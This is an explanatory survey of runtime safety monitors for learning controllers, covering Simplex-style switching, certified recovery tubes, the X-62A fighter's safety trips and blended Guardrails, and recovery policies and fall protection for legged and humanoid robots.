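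At each step, the policy proposes one command. A backup planner, which may itself be a neural network, adds a sequence of commands meant to bring the machine to safety afterwards. The monitor simulates the whole sequence and checks that it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the machine stays safe throughout and for as long as it repeats the last command. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored sequence and the machine carries out its first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the stored sequence.

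In one example, the rover is moving at 0.6 m/s, 0.40 m from the obstacle, and its stored sequence is "brake until stopped". The policy proposes hard acceleration, and the planner adds braking after it. In simulation, this new sequence ends 0.15 m from the obstacle, which is too close, so the monitor rejects it and the rover follows its stored sequence and brakes. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the policy and planner produce, as long as it starts with a safe sequence and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. The idea of a stored recovery is a little older. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the machine follows a memorised sequence back to the region covered by a conventional backup controller, which then takes over permanently.

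One test of Black-Box Simplex put 12 simulated robots on a circle and sent each to the opposite side. The monitor rejected ten proposals, and all the robots arrived. The smallest separation was 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7. Another test used simulated F-16s whose backup planner came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In a run with three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other without the protection. With Black-Box Simplex, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, and the required minimum was 1,500.

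With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet, a margin of six inches. That is acceptable only if the simulation predicts each aircraft's position almost perfectly. Computing time is another limit. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor simulating all 15 in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Running out of time would not be dangerous in itself, because the stored commands remain available, but the system would take control from the policy more often than the policy's mistakes justified.

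Both kinds of Simplex check whatever the policy happens to propose. A generator that submits candidates until one passes gives an unsafe candidate more chances to get through the check. That problem is better discussed with robot programs written by language models.

### When the policy is already recovering

An adapting controller's performance often drops before it improves. When a wheel motor weakens, the robot drifts off its path, and the adaptation law needs that error to learn the correction. A monitor that triggers on the size of the error may switch to the verified controller just as the learned policy is about to succeed. The switch reduces performance and may also stop the adaptation before it has finished.

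The monitor could instead give the learned policy a deadline to recover. Engineers time many recoveries and set a time limit that nearly all of them meet. If they have timed 19 recoveries and the next one arises in the same way, it has a 1 in 20 chance of taking longer than all 19. They also need a hard limit, which is the edge of the recoverable set. The verified controller takes over when the time runs out or the system reaches that edge, whichever comes first.

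As a made-up example, suppose the monitor trips when a robot is 0.2 m off its path, the fallback can recover it from up to 0.6 m, and the slowest of the 19 recoveries took 2.5 s to stop the drift. If the robot drifts at 0.1 m/s, it is 0.45 m off after 2.5 s, and the policy can have its full allowance. If a worse fault makes it drift at 0.25 m/s, it reaches 0.6 m after 1.6 s, and the fallback has to take over with 0.9 s of the allowance unused. (A real monitor would act slightly earlier, for the reason given in the rover example.)

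The allowance is the weaker protection when a policy changes itself, because the 19 recoveries it is based on came from earlier versions. Engineers can keep updating it, but a severe fault may push the machine out of the recoverable set before they have any new measurements. They should therefore use the allowance only to set how long the monitor waits before intervening, and rely on the hard limit for safety.

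The hard limit requires knowing how much time is left. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) points out that predicting such a deadline during operation takes a lot of computing and assumes a perfectly specified model of the machine, which the scheduling software often lacks. The paper proposes calculating beforehand how long a safety certificate stays valid, so that the scheduler only has to track elapsed time, though the certificate itself still requires the model.

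### Certifying the recovery

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) develops the hard limit into a full method. Its proof covers only the recovery controller and leaves the policy in use uncertified. Many other safety proofs try to show that the policy will never take the machine out of a safe region, which requires an accurate model of the machine at the edge of its abilities, where models are least accurate.

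The recovery controller follows a chosen safe path, and a distance function measures how far the machine is from that path. This distance provably shrinks at a rate of at least γ whenever the recovery controller is in charge and the machine starts within a distance r of the path. The states within r form a tube around the path. At the tube's edge, the controller pulls the machine inwards at a speed of at least γr, so disturbances that push outwards more slowly than γr cannot force it out.

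The monitor predicts when the policy would leave the tube and chooses a good moment before then to hand over control. The choice depends on the machine's distance from the path, the benefit of recovering, and how abruptly the commands would change. A poor choice makes the handover rougher, but handing over at any moment before the exit is safe.

In 20 simulated flights, a quadrotor had to pass an obstacle of uncertain size as fast as possible. The aggressive plan assumed a radius of 0.30 m, but the obstacle actually extended 0.66 to 0.80 m from its centre. The recovery path allowed for 0.80 m. The quadrotor reached its goal safely every time, in 5.2 s on average. A rival method that continuously blends the two controllers' commands was also safe but took 6.7 s. In seven flights the quadrotor reached the edge of the tube before the planned handover, and each time the monitor switched controllers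 immediately and the quadrotor recovered. These flights directly test the hard limit that backs up the planned delay, although seven is a small number. The quadrotor also stayed inside its tube when some gusts were stronger than the proof allows for, but the evidence for those cases comes only from the simulation.

The team also drove a full-size racing car in the rain at up to 20 m/s. A planner followed an aggressive line while the monitor forecast five seconds ahead, and the car made eight recoveries in 30 minutes. In one, the monitor scheduled the handover 0.93 s before the predicted violation. To avoid false alarms, the monitor acted on a predicted violation only if it appeared in the same place in successive forecasts, which is another way of delaying a handover. The car's error was lower after every recovery than before any of them.

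This is rare evidence from a fast, heavy machine on a hard-to-model surface. But it comes from one session on one track, and the aggressive driver was a conventional planner, not a learning policy. The proof also covers only the switch from aggressive driving to recovery. The car must have switched back between its eight recoveries, but Berrueta and colleagues leave a certified way of switching back to future work.

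### Several fallback controllers, and a model that was too simple

A single cautious fallback may have a small recoverable set, which forces early handovers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, gave a delivery robot two fallback controllers. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more situations, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and usually recovered sooner. The learned policy may stay in control as long as at least one fallback could take over from the predicted state. The slower fallback typically starts the recovery, and the faster one takes over once the robot enters its recoverable set. Jäger and colleagues calculated each recoverable set in advance for different path curvatures, so the monitor only has to look up the ones that apply to the bend ahead.

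The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path while the experimenters reversed the main controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs, using the same equations as the safety calculation, a look-ahead of one control step (0.05 s) was always enough. The largest error was 0.98 m. The team then moved to a more detailed simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and afterwards to the physical robot. These were the largest errors on circular paths:

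| Look-ahead | Detailed simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for a robot that could change speed and direction instantly. The real robot had mass, slipping wheels and slow motors, and it strayed up to 11 m from its path with the look-ahead that was sufficient in theory. A look-ahead 15 times longer kept it within the limit in every test, but the team found that figure by experiment. They suggest including slip, delay and acceleration limits in the safety calculation so that designers no longer have to tune the margin by hand.

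With a look-ahead of 0.5 s, each fallback controller kept the physical robot within 1 m when used alone, but the two together broke the limit three times. Jäger and colleagues attribute the violations to switches to the faster controller in the middle of a recovery. They then used a look-ahead of 0.6 s to protect a neural network that had learned to drive from human examples. On three runs of an urban track, the robot strayed at most 0.41 m, with about one short intervention per run.

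### Where the guarantee fails

The delivery robot's model was too simple from the start, but a good model can also go out of date. The fallback may then no longer save the machine, as with the robot on the slippery floor. If the brakes on Phan's rover lose half their force, a handover at top speed leaves a gap of 1 cm instead of 21 cm, and any further wear causes a collision.

In Neural Simplex, an outdated model also corrupts the retraining. The adaptation module uses the same model to decide which proposals to penalise, so it trains the policy to drive right up to a misplaced boundary. The number of handovers may fall as a result, which would look like progress. Phan and colleagues planned to use techniques from L1Simplex, another variant, to handle differences between the model and the machine.

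A monitor can detect an outdated model by comparing each predicted state with the state measured a moment later. When the gap exceeds what the safety calculation allowed for, the machine should slow down and widen its margins while it still has room. Switching to the fallback controller at that point may not help, because the set of states it can recover from has shrunk too. Berrueta and colleagues propose learning better recovery certificates from the recoveries a machine logs in service. That would keep the model up to date, but the certificate would also change, and engineers would need an admission test for each new version.

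Sensor errors have a similar effect, because the policy, the fallback and the monitor usually share their sensors. If the rover's distance reading is 0.25 m too long, the monitor may hand over to the fallback at a true distance of 0.16 m, and the rover hits the obstacle at about 0.36 m/s. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state, and that no obstacle is thin enough to fit between two neighbouring sensor beams. Their simulated obstacles were at least half a metre across, but a real room may contain a thin pole. Noise forced Jäger's team to compromise when they estimated the path's curvature from nearby waypoints. Using only a few waypoints caused false alarms, so on the real robot they used more, knowing that this could underestimate a sharp bend and let an unsafe command through.

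The guarantee also fails if one fault disables both controllers. Mehmood and colleagues recommend running untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash the monitor's operating system, much as NASA kept the F-15's learning network off the flight computers. Separate computers do not help if the brakes fail, because both controllers need the brakes. Having several fallbacks does not help with such faults either if the fallbacks resemble each other. Jäger's two controllers run the same algorithm with different settings, on the same wheels and sensors, so the second enlarges the recoverable set but does not protect against a broken motor.

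On a rover, a separate mechanical brake would handle many of these faults. An aircraft has no equivalent, so designers of aircraft such as the X-62A, a fighter that has flown under learned software, have to set limits that allow the aircraft to keep flying.

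## The X-62A: fighter-flying software rewritten between flights behind fixed limits

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that can imitate other aircraft. Engineers program its simulation computer with the behaviour of another design, and the aircraft then handles like that design for the pilot at a second control stick. Also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), it first flew in 1992. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Students there have used it to practise flying simulated aircraft with dangerously poor flying qualities, so it needed protection against bad controllers long before engineers installed a learned one.

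DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. It chose dogfighting, close-range combat between fighters, as a hard test for learned policies, which the programme calls *agents*. Shield AI, one of the developers, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that the agents trained in millions of simulated fights a day. In December 2022, four teams flew their agents on the real X-62A against simulated opponents (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023).

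In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The school began with defensive manoeuvres, then let the agent attack, and ended with nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

### What happens when the aircraft reaches a limit

The X-62A's main automatic protection is a system of *safety trips* that dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the system monitors over 200 limits and stayed the same when the aircraft received new computers in 2022. A trip works like the switch in Simplex. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft, and gives control to a human safety pilot.

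*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the safety of a hypothetical test on the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet. It gives examples of what the trips may monitor: angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, g-load (the force that pilots feel in a hard turn), and the position and speed of the control surfaces. The limits are tighter than the aircraft's own, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. After a trip, the X-62A goes back to handling like an ordinary F-16, so the pilot takes over a familiar aircraft.

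Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in the programme, told The Air Current that things still look bad just after a trip and then slowly get better. An aircraft that is pitching up fast keeps rotating briefly after its controller disengages, so the limits have to lie well inside the recoverable set.

The safety pilots can also disconnect the agent without waiting for the automatic monitor to trip. Two pilots were aboard for the September dogfights. Calspan (2005), which supports the aircraft's operation, described the monitor as quadruply redundant, so a single electronic fault should not disable both protections.

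### Keeping two fighters apart

The trips monitor the X-62A's own condition, so they don't stop it from flying into another aircraft. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, a separate action check prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside its airspace, with the safety pilot as a backup. The War Zone credits the trips with avoiding collisions and describes them as part of the agents, which is probably a mistake because the trips belong to the aircraft and are some 20 years older than the agents. In Have Raider, an earlier test on the same aircraft, an automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions.

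Shield AI says the dogfights had "knock-it-off" criteria, which included staying at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft and above 10,000 feet. Neither the company nor the Air Force has said whether software enforced these rules in flight or the pilots had to call a halt.

A pilot can do little to avoid a collision late in a nose-to-nose pass. The Air Force did not specify whether 1,200 miles per hour was each aircraft's speed or their closing speed. If it was the closing speed, the gap shrank by up to 1,760 feet per second, and two aircraft flying straight at each other would cross the 1,000-foot limit less than 0.6 seconds before colliding. If the pilot needs one second to react and the aircraft needs another to turn away, the pilot has to notice the danger at about 3,500 feet.

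Dogfighting pilots plan to pass to one side, and the human pilot in the other F-16 could also turn away. Even so, the safety of these passes depended much more on the agent following the separation rules than on anyone's ability to correct it.

### Why the software could change overnight

The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023, and Aerospace America reports that developers often made the changes overnight. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the USAF Test Pilot School, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that the team could load new software while the aircraft waited to take off and, in the air, switch between versions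 of an agent from one fight to the next.

Lines of code are a rough measure of change, because retraining can replace every weight in a neural network without altering a line, and a thousand new lines may affect only how the software records data. Even so, nobody could have verified a flight-critical program by traditional methods between one day's flight and the next. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Valpiani has said that no civil or military route exists for certifying learned agents in flight-critical systems.

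The trips made it possible to fly without that verification, for the same reason that Simplex can treat its untrusted controller as a black box. The monitor decides whether the angle of attack is too high by comparing a measurement with a fixed number, neither of which depends on the agent's code. Engineers would need new evidence that a pilot can recover the aircraft after a trip only if they changed the limits, the monitor or the airframe, and the team did not change the trips. Gray said that the school could therefore rate every test flight "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

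The trips had also protected the aircraft while students flew simulations of many badly behaved designs, so confidence in them did not depend on experience with one controller. The argument is weaker for separation from other aircraft, where safety depended partly on the agent's behaviour, which could change with a new version.

Each agent still had to pass tests before flying. Shield AI first tested its agents in a detailed simulation, then connected them to real aircraft hardware on the ground. An agent was expected to win more than 90% of the fights in which it attacked and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those in which it defended. The company also measured how smoothly the agent flew and how it used g-load. These tests mostly measure skill, which is reasonable when something else protects the aircraft, but they give little evidence about rare dangerous behaviour.

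Engineers retrained the agents on the ground. Pilots who switched versions in the air were choosing between finished agents, and no published account describes an agent that learned while flying, as the neural network on NASA's F-15 did. The flights are therefore evidence that a team can replace frozen models quickly, but they don't show how well the same protections would handle adaptation in the air. The trips would work the same way, but nobody would have tested the latest version's behaviour near other aircraft.

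### What the Air Force has published

In a statement quoted by The Debrief, Valpiani said that the agents broke none of the training rules, which set safety and ethical standards for mock combat. He also credited the X-62A's safety features with letting the school take greater technical risks. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, told reporters that the pilots never had to take control from an agent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

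Those statements don't mention trips, which disconnect the agent automatically. Several could have occurred on a flight in which no pilot had to intervene. The Air Force and DARPA have not published how many trips occurred, which limits caused them, or how many were false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents stayed well inside the limits or were repeatedly disconnected. Officials have also withheld the dogfight results for national security reasons. Without those results, nobody outside the programme can check whether the agents obeyed the rules only by flying timidly.

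Officials have been more open about the differences between simulation and flight, but have given examples instead of measurements. After the first flights, DARPA reported "some differences" and no major problems. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a manoeuvre that would break a real aircraft. The developers added such a rule before the live flights.

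Another problem appeared only in flight, where pilots found that Shield AI's agent approached its opponent too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested tying its approach speed to its distance from the opponent, and the developers added this to the training. Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. The rule resembles the speed limit for a robot driving towards a wall, but training only encourages an agent to follow such a rule. Enforcing it would require a monitor.

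### Blending commands instead of switching

A trip ends the test, which is inconvenient if the aircraft has to work close to its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a more gradual protection that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a backup command:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup.

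The backup is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state and finds h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then sets

λ = e^(−βh),

where β is a positive number that the designers choose. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When h falls to zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

As a made-up example, let β be 0.7, and suppose the pilot keeps commanding a roll towards forbidden airspace at 30 degrees per second while the backup commands a roll away at 10. With a margin of 3, λ is 0.12 and the aircraft rolls towards the boundary at about 25 degrees per second. With a margin of 1, the rate falls to about 10. With a margin of 0.2, the aircraft rolls away at about 5 degrees per second.

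In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-load, sometimes several at once. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and airspace limits but exceeded the g-load limits by fractions of a g, because the model simplified how the real aircraft responds to commands. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A steeper blend would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control.

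The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point with no angle of attack. The tests in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits in a real fighter are therefore valuable evidence, and they cover altitude and airspace, which the trips do not. But a learned agent might produce combinations of commands that no pilot would try.

### Live sensors in 2026

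Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and watched an agent fight a crewed F-16. The school has since tried agents on other tasks. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the technology, announced that students had flown missile-evasion agents in over 100 tests and claimed that the skill transferred well from simulation (The Aviationist, 2026). The announcement included no error rates to support the claim.

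In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had typically used simulated target data. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had listed the lack of real-world sensors and the lack of uncooperative opponents among the aircraft's limitations, and the April flights dealt with the first.

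Live sensors also add errors that the trips are poorly suited to catch. If the sensor reports the wrong position for the other jet, the agent may fly smoothly towards a collision while its own speed, g-load and angle of attack stay normal. In the same month, the school tested extra safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. It announced the tests in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* but did not publish how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed.

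A safety pilot still flies on every test, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The Air Force plans to use what it learns on drones that will accompany crewed fighters, and expects to field more than a thousand of them. Nobody will be aboard these drones to take over when a safety limit is tripped, so their fallback controller will have to steady the aircraft, avoid other traffic and fly somewhere safe to land. On the X-62A, a trained pilot has always been aboard to do most of this.

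## Legged robots that learn on their own hardware with a recovery policy

The X-62A's agents had finished training before they flew. Some researchers instead let a robot keep learning on its own hardware, because a simulator never exactly matches the real motors, joints and floor. A legged robot that learns this way will try many bad actions, and just one can make it fall and break something.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by Google researchers to prevent such falls, using a Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg four-legged robot. A *learner policy* was trained to improve at a task, and a *recovery policy* took over when the robot was close to falling and returned it to a steady stance. The learner set how often the legs stepped, what share of each step a foot spent in the air, and how the legs were timed against each other.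 In one task it also set where the feet landed. A conventional controller converted these settings into motor torques 250 times a second, which made wild movements less likely from the start.

### When the recovery policy takes over, and when it lets go

The handover depends on a *safety trigger set*, a list of states that are close to a fall but still recoverable. On the A1, the recovery policy took over if the body was lower than 0.2 m or higher than 0.3 m, tilted by more than 15 degrees, moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, or rolled faster than about 29 degrees per second. A body height below 0.1 m counted as a fall.

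A standard simplified model helps to explain the speed limit. Treat the robot as a weight at height h above one foot, moving sideways at speed v. To stop without falling, it has to put its next foot a distance

v·√(h/g)

to that side, where g is 9.8 m/s². For h = 0.25 m and v = 0.5 m/s, the distance is 0.08 m. The designers assumed that the A1 could recover if this distance was at most 0.1 m, so the trigger leaves a small margin. If the robot doesn't step, the required distance grows to 0.1 m in less than 0.04 s. The rover in the Neural Simplex experiments, whose monitor checked every 0.1 s, had far more time. Yang and colleagues then adjusted the limits on the real robot while it made random movements, so the final trigger set rests partly on trial and error.

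If the recovery policy let go as soon as the robot left the trigger set, the learner might steer it straight back in. The monitor therefore predicts what would happen with the learner in control, and returns control only if the robot would stay out of the trigger set for a chosen time. In simulated training on a narrow "catwalk" gait, a longer prediction prevented more falls but used the recovery policy more:

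| Prediction before control returns | Falls during training | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 s | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.32 s | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

Halving the limits on sideways speed and rolling also reduced falls, from 335 to 275, but it cut the reward by more than half. The real robot's computer was too slow to make any predictions, so the team used the setting with the most falls in simulation and kept the recovery policy in control for one second each time it took over.

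The learner loses one point of reward for every step the recovery policy is in control. As in Neural Simplex, the penalty applies to the action the learner proposed, even though the robot carried out a different one.

### What the robot learned in under two hours

The A1 learned to trot with less energy, walk with its left and right feet close together, and balance on two diagonally opposite legs.

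| Task | Training time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trot | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than its normal trot |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 0.09 m apart, 40.9% narrower than normal |
| Two-leg balance | 28 minutes | 4 | Up to four jumps in a row on two legs |

The count of four falls comes from *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), the company's plain-language account. The sources differ on some details. The times add up to 102 minutes, but the paper's summary gives 115. Before its real-world training, the robot managed two jumps according to the paper, but one according to Yang.

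In the trotting task, the recovery policy controlled the robot for 20% of steps at first and almost none by the end, so the learner was walking safely by itself. Two-leg balance was much harder. The learner improved but still depended on the recovery policy, which controlled 82.5% of steps at first and 67.5% at the end. The robot fell about once every seven minutes.

The experiment showed that a real robot could learn for 45 minutes without anybody picking it up, but it didn't rule out falls. The paper's mathematical result, which assumes a linear system, bounds how much an inaccurate model can worsen the robot's tracking of a safe path. It doesn't bound the number of falls, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery policy sometimes fails.

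### When the estimate of danger is learned too

Google's trigger set was a short, human-readable list of limits. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) had earlier described a system that learns both when to hand over control and how to recover. The system can therefore be used where nobody can write down the limits, for example when a robot has to avoid obstacles that it sees only through a camera.

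A neural network called a *safety critic* scores each proposed action by adding up the probabilities of breaking a rule at each later step, weighting the probability n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is below 1. If the score exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead.

γ and ε determine how early the system can react. On a real surgical robot, the team set γ to 0.55 and ε to 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then scores 0.55⁵ = 0.0503, just above ε, which triggers a handover. One that is certain to happen in six steps scores 0.028, so the learner keeps control. A larger γ gives an earlier warning, but if γ is too large, the critic can no longer distinguish safe states from dangerous ones.

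Both networks train on recorded violations before the learner starts. People can stage these gently. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of tipping over a glass slowly instead of smashing it. In one simulated task, a gripper had to pull out one block without toppling the others. The recordings for that task contained 20,000 steps, of which 363 showed a violation.

On the surgical robot, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method, in three runs of each. Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was in control when violations occurred. In the block task, it was in control for 95% to 98% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger, but either the warning came too late or the recovery policy couldn't prevent the accident. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy wasn't in control for any of the violations,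 so the critic had not detected the danger in any of them.

Google's team tested its own version of Recovery RL on the A1's catwalk task. Neither method let the robot fall during the first batch of training. But Recovery RL kept the recovery policy in control for 75.6% of steps, compared with 6.8% for Google's method, and left the learner little chance to practise. In simulation, Recovery RL used its recovery policy about four times as often as Google's method with a 0.16 s prediction, and the robot still fell 603 times instead of 335. The learned critic was too cautious in safe states and missed some dangerous ones. (The comparison comes from the team behind the rival method, which may have tuned its own system more carefully.)

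### What a learned fallback gives up

Simplex depends on a verified fallback with a known recoverable set. A learned fallback also has a recoverable set, but nobody has calculated it, so engineers can only test the fallback from many states and hope that it behaves similarly in the states between them.

Recovery RL updates its critic and recovery policy while the robot works, so earlier tests may not apply to the updated versions. Engineers may be able to avoid this with little loss of performance by freezing both networks after the initial training on recorded violations and testing them once. In the block task, the system did much worse without that initial training, but stopping the later updates made much less difference. In simulation, Google's team froze its learned recovery policy before the learner started training.

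The critic and the recovery policy can also be wrong about the same actions. Recovery RL trains the recovery policy to choose actions that the critic scores as safe. If the critic scores a dangerous action as safe, the recovery policy is likely to choose it, and the monitor will not flag it because it relies on the same critic.

The critic's scores are least reliable in states that the robot has rarely visited, because its neural network estimates them from states that may look similar but behave differently. Even a large recording contains few accidents. A kind of accident that happens once in 10,000 steps would appear only about twice in 20,000. When the protection works, it also keeps the robot away from the most dangerous states, which leaves little new data about them for training the critic. Meanwhile, the learning policy keeps changing, and a faster gait can take the robot into states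 that no recording covers.

Google's team tried a learned recovery policy on the real A1 and found that a conventional controller tuned in simulation worked better, which is some direct evidence against learned fallbacks. They suggest the conventional controller did better because it had fewer parameters that could be wrong outside the simulator. All the hardware results in the table come from this controller, so they are weak evidence for learned recovery.

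A learned critic can still be useful as an alarm. In the block task it detected nearly all the situations that ended in a violation, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that it could alert a human supervisor. That would help with a slow robot arm, but no supervisor could react in the 0.04 s available when an A1 stumbles.

### Protection from outside the robot

More recent work puts the protection outside the learning robot. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used four elastic ropes to hang ToddlerBot, a humanoid 0.56 m tall and weighing 3.4 kg, from an industrial robot arm. As ToddlerBot walked on a treadmill, the arm followed its movements and measured the pull on the ropes. If the humanoid leaned too far or pulled too hard sideways, the system stopped the trial, and the arm lifted the humanoid and set it up for another. During training, the arm slowly lowered by 2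 cm, until the humanoid carried nearly all its own weight.

ToddlerBot doubled its walking speed in 20 minutes. The team trained its policy in simulation and froze the network's weights before the real trials. Training on the hardware changed only a short set of input numbers that describe the robot's physical properties. This resembles bounded adaptation, because the training can only select among behaviours that the network already contains, some of which may be unsafe. In another task, the robot learned from scratch to swing on the ropes within 15 minutes. The arm and the robot's low weight were its main protection in that task.

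Hu and colleagues chose a light robot so that it could practise unattended without damaging itself or its surroundings. They expect the method to work for full-size humanoids, since industrial arms can lift up to 600 kg, but they tested it only on ToddlerBot. The arm protects the robot only in the laboratory, so a robot that keeps learning after it leaves needs another form of protection.

Limiting force is an older option. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, let a robot arm use more torque only as it broke safety rules less often. They assumed that the worst possible damage grows in proportion to torque, and set

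torque limit = acceptable damage / predicted rate of unsafe behaviour.

In a made-up example where the acceptable damage is 1, an arm that behaves unsafely in half its trials gets a limit of 2, and one that does so in a tenth gets a limit of 10. If the next update might double the second arm's rate, its limit drops to 5 before it tries the update. This works for an arm bolted to a table, but a walking robot needs a certain torque to stand, so lowering the limit could itself cause a fall.

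Fences protect people whether a robot's policy is good or bad. Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. But Held and colleagues point out that a robot that learns in an isolated area gets no practice around people, so a good record there is weak evidence of how it will behave outside.

### Why cutting the power is not a safe state

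An emergency stop on a factory arm cuts the power and applies the brakes, and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so its legs may fold if the power goes off, and it may tip over if brakes lock the joints. A study group at the engineering association IEEE warns in its report on humanoid standards that engineers must generally assume a locked pose to be unstable (IEEE, 2025).

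A fall that only interrupts an experiment with ToddlerBot could seriously injure someone standing next to a full-size humanoid. A falling robot releases about m·g·h of energy, where m is its mass and h is the height of its centre of mass. ToddlerBot releases about 9 joules and the A1 about 31. Neura Robotics' 4NE1, a humanoid that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), releases about 700 joules if its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor. If a robot 1.7 m tall tips over with its joints locked, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s.

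The IEEE group proposes grading robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to everything at once |
| 1 | Use brakes to absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | Curl up to take less space and cover dangerous parts, whatever is nearby |
| 3 | Look at the surroundings, then plan and carry out a quick move to a safe state |
| 4 | Always operate so that a failure or power loss cannot endanger anyone nearby |

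A variant of Level 3 keeps enough energy in reserve to finish the move after the main supply fails. Level 3 still needs working sensors and a working planner, and either may have failed. Level 4 avoids this by restricting normal operation, for example by having the robot stay in postures from which it would collapse away from a person. The simplest way to reach Level 4 is to keep the robot at a distance. A robot 1.7 m tall can't topple onto someone standing 3 m away, but it also can't hand them a tool from there.

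Neura's founder told Mint that after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, the 4NE1 first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This behavior is close to Level 2. The Mint article includes no test results.

Researchers have also trained robots to protect themselves when they fall. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a small neural network that predicts when a fall has become unavoidable with a learned policy that softens the landing. On a full-scale Unitree G1 humanoid, falls with this system went significantly better than unprotected falls. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot learned to form a protective triangle with its arms. These learned fallbacks have the weaknesses described above, but an error matters less when the robot is going to fall anyway. A false alarm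 is worse, because it could make a robot fall when it might have stayed upright.

SafeFall's stated aim is to limit damage to the robot, but the landing that damages the robot least might be on top of a person. SafeFall also needs power, while padding works without it and with any policy. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports tests of soft protectors on a humanoid that lost power while dancing and on one that fell from a second floor.

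### Standards for machines that have to balance

Most robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stays upright without active balancing. The IEEE group found only one standard whose scope doesn't exclude legged machines, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. It covers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far from the base. Manufacturers therefore have to work out for themselves how to show that a humanoid is safe enough.

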